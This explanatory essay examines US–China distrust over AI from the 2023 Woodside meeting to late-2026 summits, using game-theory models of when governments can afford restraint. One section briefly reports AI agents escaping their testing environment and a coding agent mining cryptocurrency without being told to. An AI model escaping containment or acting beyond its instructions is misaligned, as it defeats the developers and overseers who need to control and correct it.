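# Mutual distrust in US–China AI relations and the role of hawkish officials

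## The two governments, their hawks and their talks on AI since 2023

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the leaders of both countries say that people must stay in control of it. In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their governments should prevent the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Beijing's official readout, published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

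Yet each government distrusts the other's motives for seeking such promises. Chinese officials tend to see American proposals for limits as attempts to hold China back. Many Americans who have dealt with Beijing suspect it would use talks to win concessions or collect secrets. Three years of diplomacy have so far produced a declaration on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, an agreement to open a channel for AI incidents, and a spoken understanding on military AI.

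A hawk expects a rival to exploit restraint and so prefers pressure, denial or force to concessions. A dove gives more weight to the danger of escalation and favors negotiation or reassurance. Chinese officials and institutions that put security and rivalry with the United States first are usually called hardliners. "Hawk" and "dove" describe a position on an issue, not a party, and one person can hold both kinds of view. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI development on September 12, 2026. He also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Trump, who calls Xi a friend, rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

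### Three kinds of distrust

Distrust between governments is the expectation that the other side will not act as its statements imply. In US–China dealings over AI, this distrust takes three forms, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Distrust of motives, the suspicion that an offer to cooperate serves some other purpose, exists on both sides. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally assume that any American initiative to limit a capability is a trap. In July 2026, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). US officials allege that China sends spies to track-two talks, the unofficial meetings of academics and retired officials. Some American arguments for talks are also unlikely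 to reassure Beijing. The former officials interviewed by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* valued the talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

Distrust of compliance is the fear that a rival will secretly cheat after a deal. A government can have this fear even if it believes its rival means well today, because nobody has yet established an independent way to check an AI safety agreement. For example, neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

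The remaining form of distrust is doubt about whether a government can bind its own agencies and companies, however sincere its leaders are. Several Chinese agencies oversee AI, which makes it hard for Americans to work out whom to negotiate with. The quarrel over distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how this doubt can lead to the other forms of distrust. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. On September 8 the FBI and the National Security Agency made a similar charge against Chinese labs and added that the Chinese government probably knew. The April accusation left open that Beijing might lack control of its firms, while the September one suggested that it had chosen not to stop them. Chinese officials, for their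 part, are wary of accepting rules that would not apply to American companies, and the Trump administration is divided over how to regulate those companies.

### Woodside and Geneva

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times later reported that Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The two leaders authorized follow-up diplomacy.

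That effort opened in Geneva on May 14, 2024, behind closed doors. Seth Center, a State Department official, led a large US delegation that included Daniel Remler, who headed AI policy at the department. The Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, a regional office rather than a technical one, gave China's public account afterward.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegates arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI, but their Chinese counterparts treated the subject as almost theoretical and quickly moved the conversation to export controls, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

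*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) compares the summaries that the two governments issued the next day, which differed sharply in emphasis. Adrienne Watson, speaking for the US National Security Council, called the discussions "candid and constructive". She said that the American side had stressed safe, secure and trustworthy AI and had raised concerns about misuse of the technology, including by China, but she did not specify the misuse. The Chinese foreign ministry department also called the exchange constructive, but said that Beijing had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI, which is a complaint about containment more than a position on safety. In these summaries, the two governments agreed on little more than that AI carries risks as well as opportunities.

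The talks went badly partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader discussion. Procedure was also a problem. Center has since complained that China's "scripted" approach to diplomacy does not suit a subject as new and fluid as AI, and American veterans of the talks say it is hard to get Chinese participants who have the authority to negotiate and do more than repeat prepared points. Center and Remler, the participants who have spoken by name, are both American, so this account of the failure comes from only one side.

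Sullivan and Remler also disagree about what the Chinese delegates believed. In Sullivan's view, Chinese officials were less "AGI-pilled" than Americans, meaning that they did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform everything. AGI is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Officials who thought that way would sincerely consider loss of control, meaning an AI system that its developers cannot stop or correct, a remote worry. Remler doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in AGI and unaware of its risks, and attributes China's position in the race to falling behind, not to strategic choice. If Sullivan is right, better evidence of danger should have changed Beijing's mind. Remler's reading makes it more plausible that the indifference was a bargaining position, which evidence alone would not change.

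### The nuclear statement and the gap that followed

After Geneva, the two governments declared in Peru in November 2024 that humans should retain control of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, a phrase that could also cover warning systems and communications. Under either description, the declaration dealt with only one use of AI, and neither government wanted to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. Sullivan claimed only that it showed the two countries could do something on AI together.

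Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but found them far more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. No official AI talks took place in 2025. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal discussions with China on governing AI. He said they believed the winner of the race would take everything, so the United States had to go faster.

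### Mythos, runaway agents and the return to talks

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic unveiled Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its capabilities. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. The model alarmed both Beijing and Washington, prompting quiet discussions before Trump's trip to China in May about reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a line of communication for AI like those the two countries have in other sensitive fields, though its form was still undecided.

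A cyber-capable model probably had this effect, where talk of runaway AI had not, because people in both countries can worry about an attack on their banks without accepting a theory about machines escaping human control. Remler adds that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

Over the following months the more speculative danger, losing control of AI, also became harder to dismiss. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, revealed that thousands of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped their testing environment. A Chinese internet regulator responded by warning of "extreme loss of control". In China, the technology company Alibaba had disclosed in 2025 that a coding agent mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and in March 2026 the government warned of data leaks from another popular agent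 and banned state workers from using it. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement, the kind of worry that Chinese delegates had called academic two years earlier.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, and agreed with Xi to restart the AI dialogue. Early assessments differed. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

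Events over the summer mostly supported the doubters. American officials hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's return visit in September, and above all for a joint working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, they got AI onto the agenda of a trade meeting. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's side on trade, met in New York on September 20 and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. It was also the first official AI dialogue of Trump's presidency.

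With AI on the trade agenda, a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could easily stall the safety talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. But Bessent and He meet often and their presidents listen to them, advantages the Geneva delegations could not count on.

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. He and Trump established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), though some analysts thought the working-level steps were important.

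The two governments' accounts differ even on the name of the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, most of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the new body is called the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Trump administration now uses that term, or SI, for all AI, although most specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems far better than humans at nearly all mental work. The Chinese list, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" and does not use the new term. The label itself matters little, but publishing different names for a forum they have just created is a poor sign for the two governments' precision.

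Bessent described the dialogue on November 10 as protection against shared risks and misunderstanding between the two systems, and warned that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

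Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In a sign of warmth, Xi went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that officials in Beijing saw divisions within the administration behind the new curbs, and so had reason to build ties with Trump himself.

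The main result on AI from the Shenzhen summit is the understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from Bessent's television interview, and no written statement from the meeting contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remarks on human control cover all AI and commit him to nothing specific. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but also said that "we have to watch it". Both men can therefore endorse human control and mean different things by it. Xi treats it as a reason for the two governments to coordinate, whereas Trump seems to regard it as something each country can handle domestically.

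UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report of November 21, gave November 27 as the confirmed date for the next AI dialogue, but by early December it was unclear whether it had taken place. Military contacts had meanwhile grown, with a crisis-communications meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3 and talks in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea. But a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two forces was moving slowly because of differing views inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

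Trump said on December 5 that Xi would come to the Group of 20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15, as Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported. It would be their fourth meeting of the year. The White House has chosen Trump's golf resort near Miami as the venue.

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States leads China by a wide margin in computing power and money, but by much less in AI models. China has about one-seventh of the computing power of the United States, according to an unsourced estimate in the Hindustan Times article. Bessent said Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind", though he speaks for the government whose export controls aim to keep it behind. The best processor Chinese buyers can get under license from the American chipmaker Nvidia is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few of them while they try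 to build their own.

The financial gap may matter as much. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compared OpenAI, then valued at close to $800 billion, with leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies, valued at around $20 billion, a ratio of about forty to one.

The best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by some months, and American labs also have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese labs have released a run of impressive models since April 2026. How they do this with a fraction of the computing power is disputed. The White House argued in its memo on distillation that copying reproduces much of the performance of leading models at a fraction of the cost, while China's commerce ministry defends distillation as standard industry practice. Remler notes that heads of top Chinese labs complain openly about their shortage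 of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up.

Analysts disagree about whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Scott Kennedy, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans focus on reaching AGI, while China wants to spread AI through factories, robots and the rest of its economy. In September, the Hindustan Times article described Chinese labs as no less focused on superintelligence than their American rivals. Both accounts could be true if the government cares most about applications and the labs have ambitions of their own. But Sheehan says that people in the American AI world are so sure of AGI's importance that they wonder whether the talk of applications is cover for a secret program "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

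The size of the gap also affects who wants to negotiate. China has long resisted bilateral talks in areas where it believes it is behind, and has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government now thinks Beijing may drop that condition, because Chinese labs' recent models have made it more confident. A narrower gap could make China more willing to negotiate, but it would also make Washington more nervous about any restraint that might cause it to lose its lead.

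## How distrust can block a deal that both sides want

Two governments can both prefer restraint to a race and still end up racing. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic explanation. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so a policy that would benefit a state if others cooperated may bring disaster if they do not. States therefore protect themselves, and many of the ways they do so make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma.

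Jervis points out that people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, whereas the steps a country takes to protect itself can threaten other countries. Britain long needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do that could also seize German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon.

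American chip controls work in a similar way. Washington defends them as a security measure, Beijing treats them as containment, and Chinese firms try to make their own chips, which gives Washington a new reason to worry. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. They usually can't do that with AI, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own banking software can find the same flaws in a rival's. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the military and civilian applications of general-purpose AI nearly indistinguishable.

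### Two diagnoses of the same rival

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes how insecurity can reinforce itself. States tend to assume the worst of one another and respond accordingly, while their leaders form rigid images of their own intentions and the other side's. Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that reinforces itself, with each side's hostile behavior provoking more from the other.

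In the spiral model, a threat frightens a state that only wants safety, so that state arms itself further. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor that doubts its opponents' will to fight, and a concession encourages it to take more. According to a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain war by misperception, but leaders in a spiral wrongly expect threats to make the other side comply, whereas leaders who face an aggressor wrongly expect concessions to do so. Often either threats or concessions would work, and the other would make matters worse. In a later essay, summarized in adambrown.info's *War and Misperception*, Jervis associated the spiral with the First World War and failed deterrence with the Second.

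Hawks and doves often want the same outcome but disagree about China's motives. A dove can read China's "stern stance" on American restrictions at the Geneva talks as a weaker country's fear of being held down, and would offer reassurance. A hawk can read it as a bargaining tactic by a government that would accept any relaxation and keep racing. The evidence rarely settles the argument, because frightened and ambitious states both build up their capabilities. Amodei's mix of a slowdown and tighter export limits makes sense for someone who wants mutual restraint but doubts that Beijing would offer it freely. Some hawks do want American supremacy for its own sake, and they disagree with doves about goals.

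Another political scientist, Andrew Kydd, gave the hawks some support in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which argues that distrust is justified more often than the spiral model suggests. In his models, two states that want only security can frighten each other into hostility, but most spirals involve at least one state with real ambitions. Kydd thinks the Cold War began that way, with an initially trusting United States and a suspicious, possibly expansionist Soviet Union.

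### The assurance game

Kydd treats trust as a probability. He defines it as a belief that the other side is "willing to reciprocate cooperation" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*). Cooperation then depends on how strong that belief is.

The simplest case is Rousseau's stag hunt, which Jervis also uses. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay is better off chasing the rabbit. A hunter who voices this doubt can make the distrust worse, because the others then have a reason to expect him to leave.

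Game theorists also call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma. Applied to two governments and AI, it has four outcomes, each with a value to the government making the choice:

- R: both governments restrain themselves.
- T: it races while the other restrains itself.
- P: both race.
- S: it restrains itself while the other races.

In an assurance game, each government does better by showing restraint if the other does, and by racing if the other races. Both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

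Suppose that a government puts the probability of the other's restraint at p. Restraint then has an expected value of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing has an expected value of pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is worthwhile when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's restraint at which one's own restraint is worthwhile:

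**p\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))**

P − S is what a government loses if it is exploited, holding back while its rival races. R − T is what it loses by spoiling a good deal. The larger the first loss is relative to the second, the more trust a government needs to hold back.

If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. These payoffs and the probabilities used with them are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

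A hawk and a dove in Washington could agree on all of these payoffs, reason correctly, and still favor different policies because they disagree about how likely China is to restrain itself. A dove who puts the probability at 0.8 expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. A hawk who puts it at 0.3 expects 1.2 from restraint and 2.3 from racing.

Now suppose each government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that hawks control the other, and that only non-hawks would restrain themselves. Each then sees at most a 0.6 chance that the other will show restraint. This is below the 0.67 needed to justify restraint, so both governments race, even if doves run them. If both estimates were accurate and independent, there would be a 0.36 chance that hawks controlled neither government. Even then, both would race and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they could have had through mutual restraint.

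This result does not depend on why the hawks race. Some may want supremacy while others only expect to be cheated, but a foreign government sees the same data centers either way.

Officials can also fail to consider a deal at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo that recommended building a railway toward the Persian–Afghan border. The memo covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would. An analysis that omits mutual restraint will nearly always favor racing.

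### Needing less trust

Jervis lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a part of the formula. Four of them lower the threshold: a better outcome from mutual restraint (higher R), a smaller loss from being exploited (higher S), a smaller gain from cheating (lower T), and a worse outcome from racing (lower P). The fifth is a stronger belief that the other side will cooperate, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

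Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma more than any other factor. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about S, the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival goes ahead. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

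Early detection of cheating, which depends on verification, can raise S, because a government that learns within weeks that its rival has resumed a forbidden project can restart its own before it falls far behind. If S rises from 0 to 1.5, the threshold drops to 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. A belief of 0.6 is then enough, even though neither government trusts the other more than before. Jervis described a similar effect, in which a state that can withstand being cheated for a while can wait to see what the other does instead of racing as a precaution. Two governments that are each sure the other will race will still both race.

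Threats change different payoffs. Suppose each government credibly threatens to sabotage the other's AI project if it races, as in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). This makes racing less attractive, so T falls to 2 and P to 1. The threshold is 1 / (2 + 1), again 0.33. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such threats might be enough to slow AI without any actual sabotage, but they worry that the situation would be stable only if each country had a clear view of the other's projects.

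A target can also treat a threat as evidence about who runs the government that made it. If the target raises its estimate of the chance that hawks are in charge from 0.4 to 0.7, the chance it assigns to restraint falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the deal fails anyway.

| Illustrative case (R = 4 throughout) | T | P | S | Threshold | Belief | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
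| Starting point | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Early detection of cheating | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Sabotage threat, belief unchanged | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sabotage threat, belief falls | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A threat that lowered belief only to 0.4 would still have made restraint worthwhile, so the case for threatening a rival depends on how much trust the threat destroys. If the spiral model fits, the loss could be large. Under the deterrence model, the rival had no peaceful intentions to begin with, so what matters is that the threat makes racing less attractive.

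### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Everything so far assumes that R is greater than T. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so each government would rather race alone than have both hold back, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If T in the example rises from 3 to 5, racing has the higher payoff whether the other government restrains itself (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The formula then gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. Even complete trust would not help, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for cheating, could make restraint worthwhile.

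Many people expect a race because they think the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments alert enough to take the dangers seriously would also see that a lag of months could leave them behind permanently. He argued that any arms-control agreement would therefore be unstable, because the temptation to break out of it would be too great. Another commentator, Hunter Ash, has argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to using it and leaves the loser no way to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes both arguments and disputes them.

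Katzke and Futerman accept that winning the race could bring a decisive advantage, but argue that this prospect makes racing self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack such a project before it was finished. Capabilities would have to grow very quickly to produce that advantage, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of it would also gain overwhelming power inside their own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. These dangers lower T as well as P, because even a country that races alone may end up with a war or a machine it cannot control.

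In Katzke and Futerman's sample payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. This reading assumes that their table lists the second player's payoff first. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side that puts the chance of the other side also showing restraint above 1 / (8 + 1), or about 0.11. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support a deal.

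That conclusion depends heavily on S being only slightly worse than P. But Katzke and Futerman also assume that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If S were −20 instead of 0, the threshold would be 0.72. A mutual race also carries a good chance of leaving a state at its rival's mercy, so P should fall too, which narrows the gap again. Still, the more a government fears subjugation, the more trust it may need. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States held back, so it goes ahead for the sake of survival.

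In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first accept the assumptions about the technology and its decisive advantage, and start from a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. They then cut P to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war. Next they question the decisive advantage and cut T to 3, because a small lead might not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival could steal or distill the leading model or attack the data centers that run it. R now equals T and the threshold is 1, so restraint makes sense only if a side is certain that the other will also hold back. Finally, they raise R to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which turns the game into an assurance game with a threshold of 0.33.

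The result depends on the increase in R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, which assumes that cooperation works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, not on the exact numbers. This is a serious limit because the order identifies the game but doesn't show how much trust cooperation requires.

They also argue, without relying on the numbers, that racing could create the opponent it was meant to beat, because they saw no race to AGI yet in 2025. They cited modest government investment, the movement of researchers between countries and the open release of many leading models. That evidence is now dated, because Chinese labs seem to be pursuing superintelligence too. The warning that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling still applies to governments, which have more room than labs to change course.

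### How large the prize and the danger would have to be

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, give a formal test. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and c the harm to both countries if either one speeds up at the expense of safety. A cautious country facing a faster rival wins with probability x, which is below one-half. Speeding up alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the expected gain is

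g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the prize, g, is greater than the shared danger, c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game like the assurance game. With these payoffs, the trust threshold simplifies to p\* = g / c. For an illustrative g of 3, cooperation is impossible when c is 2, but the threshold is 0.75 when c is 4 and only 0.3 when c is 10. So two officials who agree about the prize can be playing different games if one of them thinks loss of control is unlikely. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is only about g. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

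The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* frames the same dispute in terms of the probability of catastrophe. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 percent chance of losing control is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the two are equally large, the chance has to reach 50 percent. The essay also shows that how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect which of the two games applies.

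This is correct, but the hawks' fear of losing still affects whether a deal is possible. With the same ninefold ratio and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the essay's payoffs imply a trust threshold of 0.44 if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 0.62 if losing is three times as bad. Governments whose trust in each other cannot exceed 0.6 could reach a deal in the first case but not in the second, although both are assurance games.

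The gap between the countries also matters. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that wins by racing runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race where luck plays little part, the paper's formulas imply that both would race if losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced, so trust decides the outcome only between those two values.

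When one country is well ahead, it may be willing to pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up. Reassurance would do little in that case, because the country behind isn't acting out of fear. The large American lead in computing power suggests this danger is real, but the much smaller gap in models suggests a close race, with both countries tempted to push ahead.

Players who expect to deal with each other indefinitely can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish cheating later. AI rivals may not have that chance for long. In Abraham and colleagues' version with repeated decisions, the game ends when somebody builds AGI. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings good returns in the meantime. If officials believe that AGI is close, the threat of later punishment deters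 cheating much less.

The payoffs alone cannot settle the dispute over which game is being played, because nobody knows the size of the first-mover advantage or the chance of losing control. A government can still act on its own view of them and a guess about its rival's view. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge, meaning that each government must recognize the danger and know that the other recognizes it. Misunderstandings may be especially harmful when they stay hidden. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps.

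These models also treat each country as a single player, a simplification that Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that American presidents face elections every four years, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest. Jervis argued more generally that leaders cannot bind their successors to agreements. A Chinese official who fully trusts the current administration still has to guess who will hold power in Washington after January 2029.

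## Hawkish officials in Washington

Washington has several kinds of China hawk. Some want to deny Chinese firms advanced chips, some would refuse to discuss AI with Beijing, and some would talk while keeping up the pressure. Others mainly want the United States to win the AI race without regulation slowing it down.

President Trump is the hardest to classify. He rejects restraint for American AI as firmly as any hawk. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he has called losing the race "not acceptable". The same month he dismissed growing concern about AI's dangers as a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed from runaway AI is a strong and smart president, according to the newspaper's *AI crisis heightens the stakes of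 Xi's visit to Washington*. His administration has been less absolute. The newest models alarmed parts of it over the summer, and it came to accept a loose federal framework for releasing them.

Trump avoids putting the pressure on China that most hawks want. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. He has also held up a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and ordered the Pentagon to stop calling China a major threat in a strategy document, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce*.

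Trump's cabinet is divided over limits on chip exports to China. Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, was a leading China hawk in the Senate, and his State Department pushed hardest for limits. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and much of the National Security Council staff also want broader limits, according to New York Times reporting relayed by IANS, an Indian news agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export rules, has argued for softer ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants tight controls and also leads the AI talks with Beijing. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes a senior official calling Bessent and Greer the "point guys on China." In September, Trump's team was still split over whether to negotiate with China on AI.

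In Congress, these positions do not closely follow party lines. Semafor asked senators about the planned AI dialogue after Trump's May visit to Beijing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, backed the dialogue and hoped for some kind of international agreement.

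Similar alliances have formed over chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has worked on export controls with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants tighter controls but calls Trump's approach pragmatic and thinks destroying Nvidia would benefit China. Mast will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but the push for controls will probably continue because Democrats plan to portray Trump as soft on national security.

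### The case for keeping China behind

One of the most developed arguments for the hawkish position comes from Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that both countries want to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, but argues that Beijing cares more about catching up. He estimates that China is eight months behind. In his view, China believes it can close that gap and treats safety talks as a way to get the technology it lacks. His main evidence is that the Chinese delegation focused on export controls in Geneva in 2024.

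On this view, the American lead would make a deal possible. McGuire thinks Beijing will not accept real limits while it has a chance of catching up and no fear of punishment for cheating. Much tighter controls could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to fear American models and would value even modest limits on them. China would also be more likely to comply, because Washington could use its better models to detect violations and retaliate.

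McGuire recommends talks confined to safety, with chips excluded, alongside "maximum pressure" on exports. He rejects both loosening controls in the hope that a stronger China behaves well and waiting for a disaster to change Beijing's mind. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators made no progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within a year of it, but he would rather not rely on a similar crisis over AI.

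Many people in the American AI industry share the belief that safety depends on staying ahead. Sarah Heck, who runs public policy at Anthropic, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in staying ahead. In May, Bessent told CNBC that Washington could hold AI talks with Beijing because the United States was in the lead.

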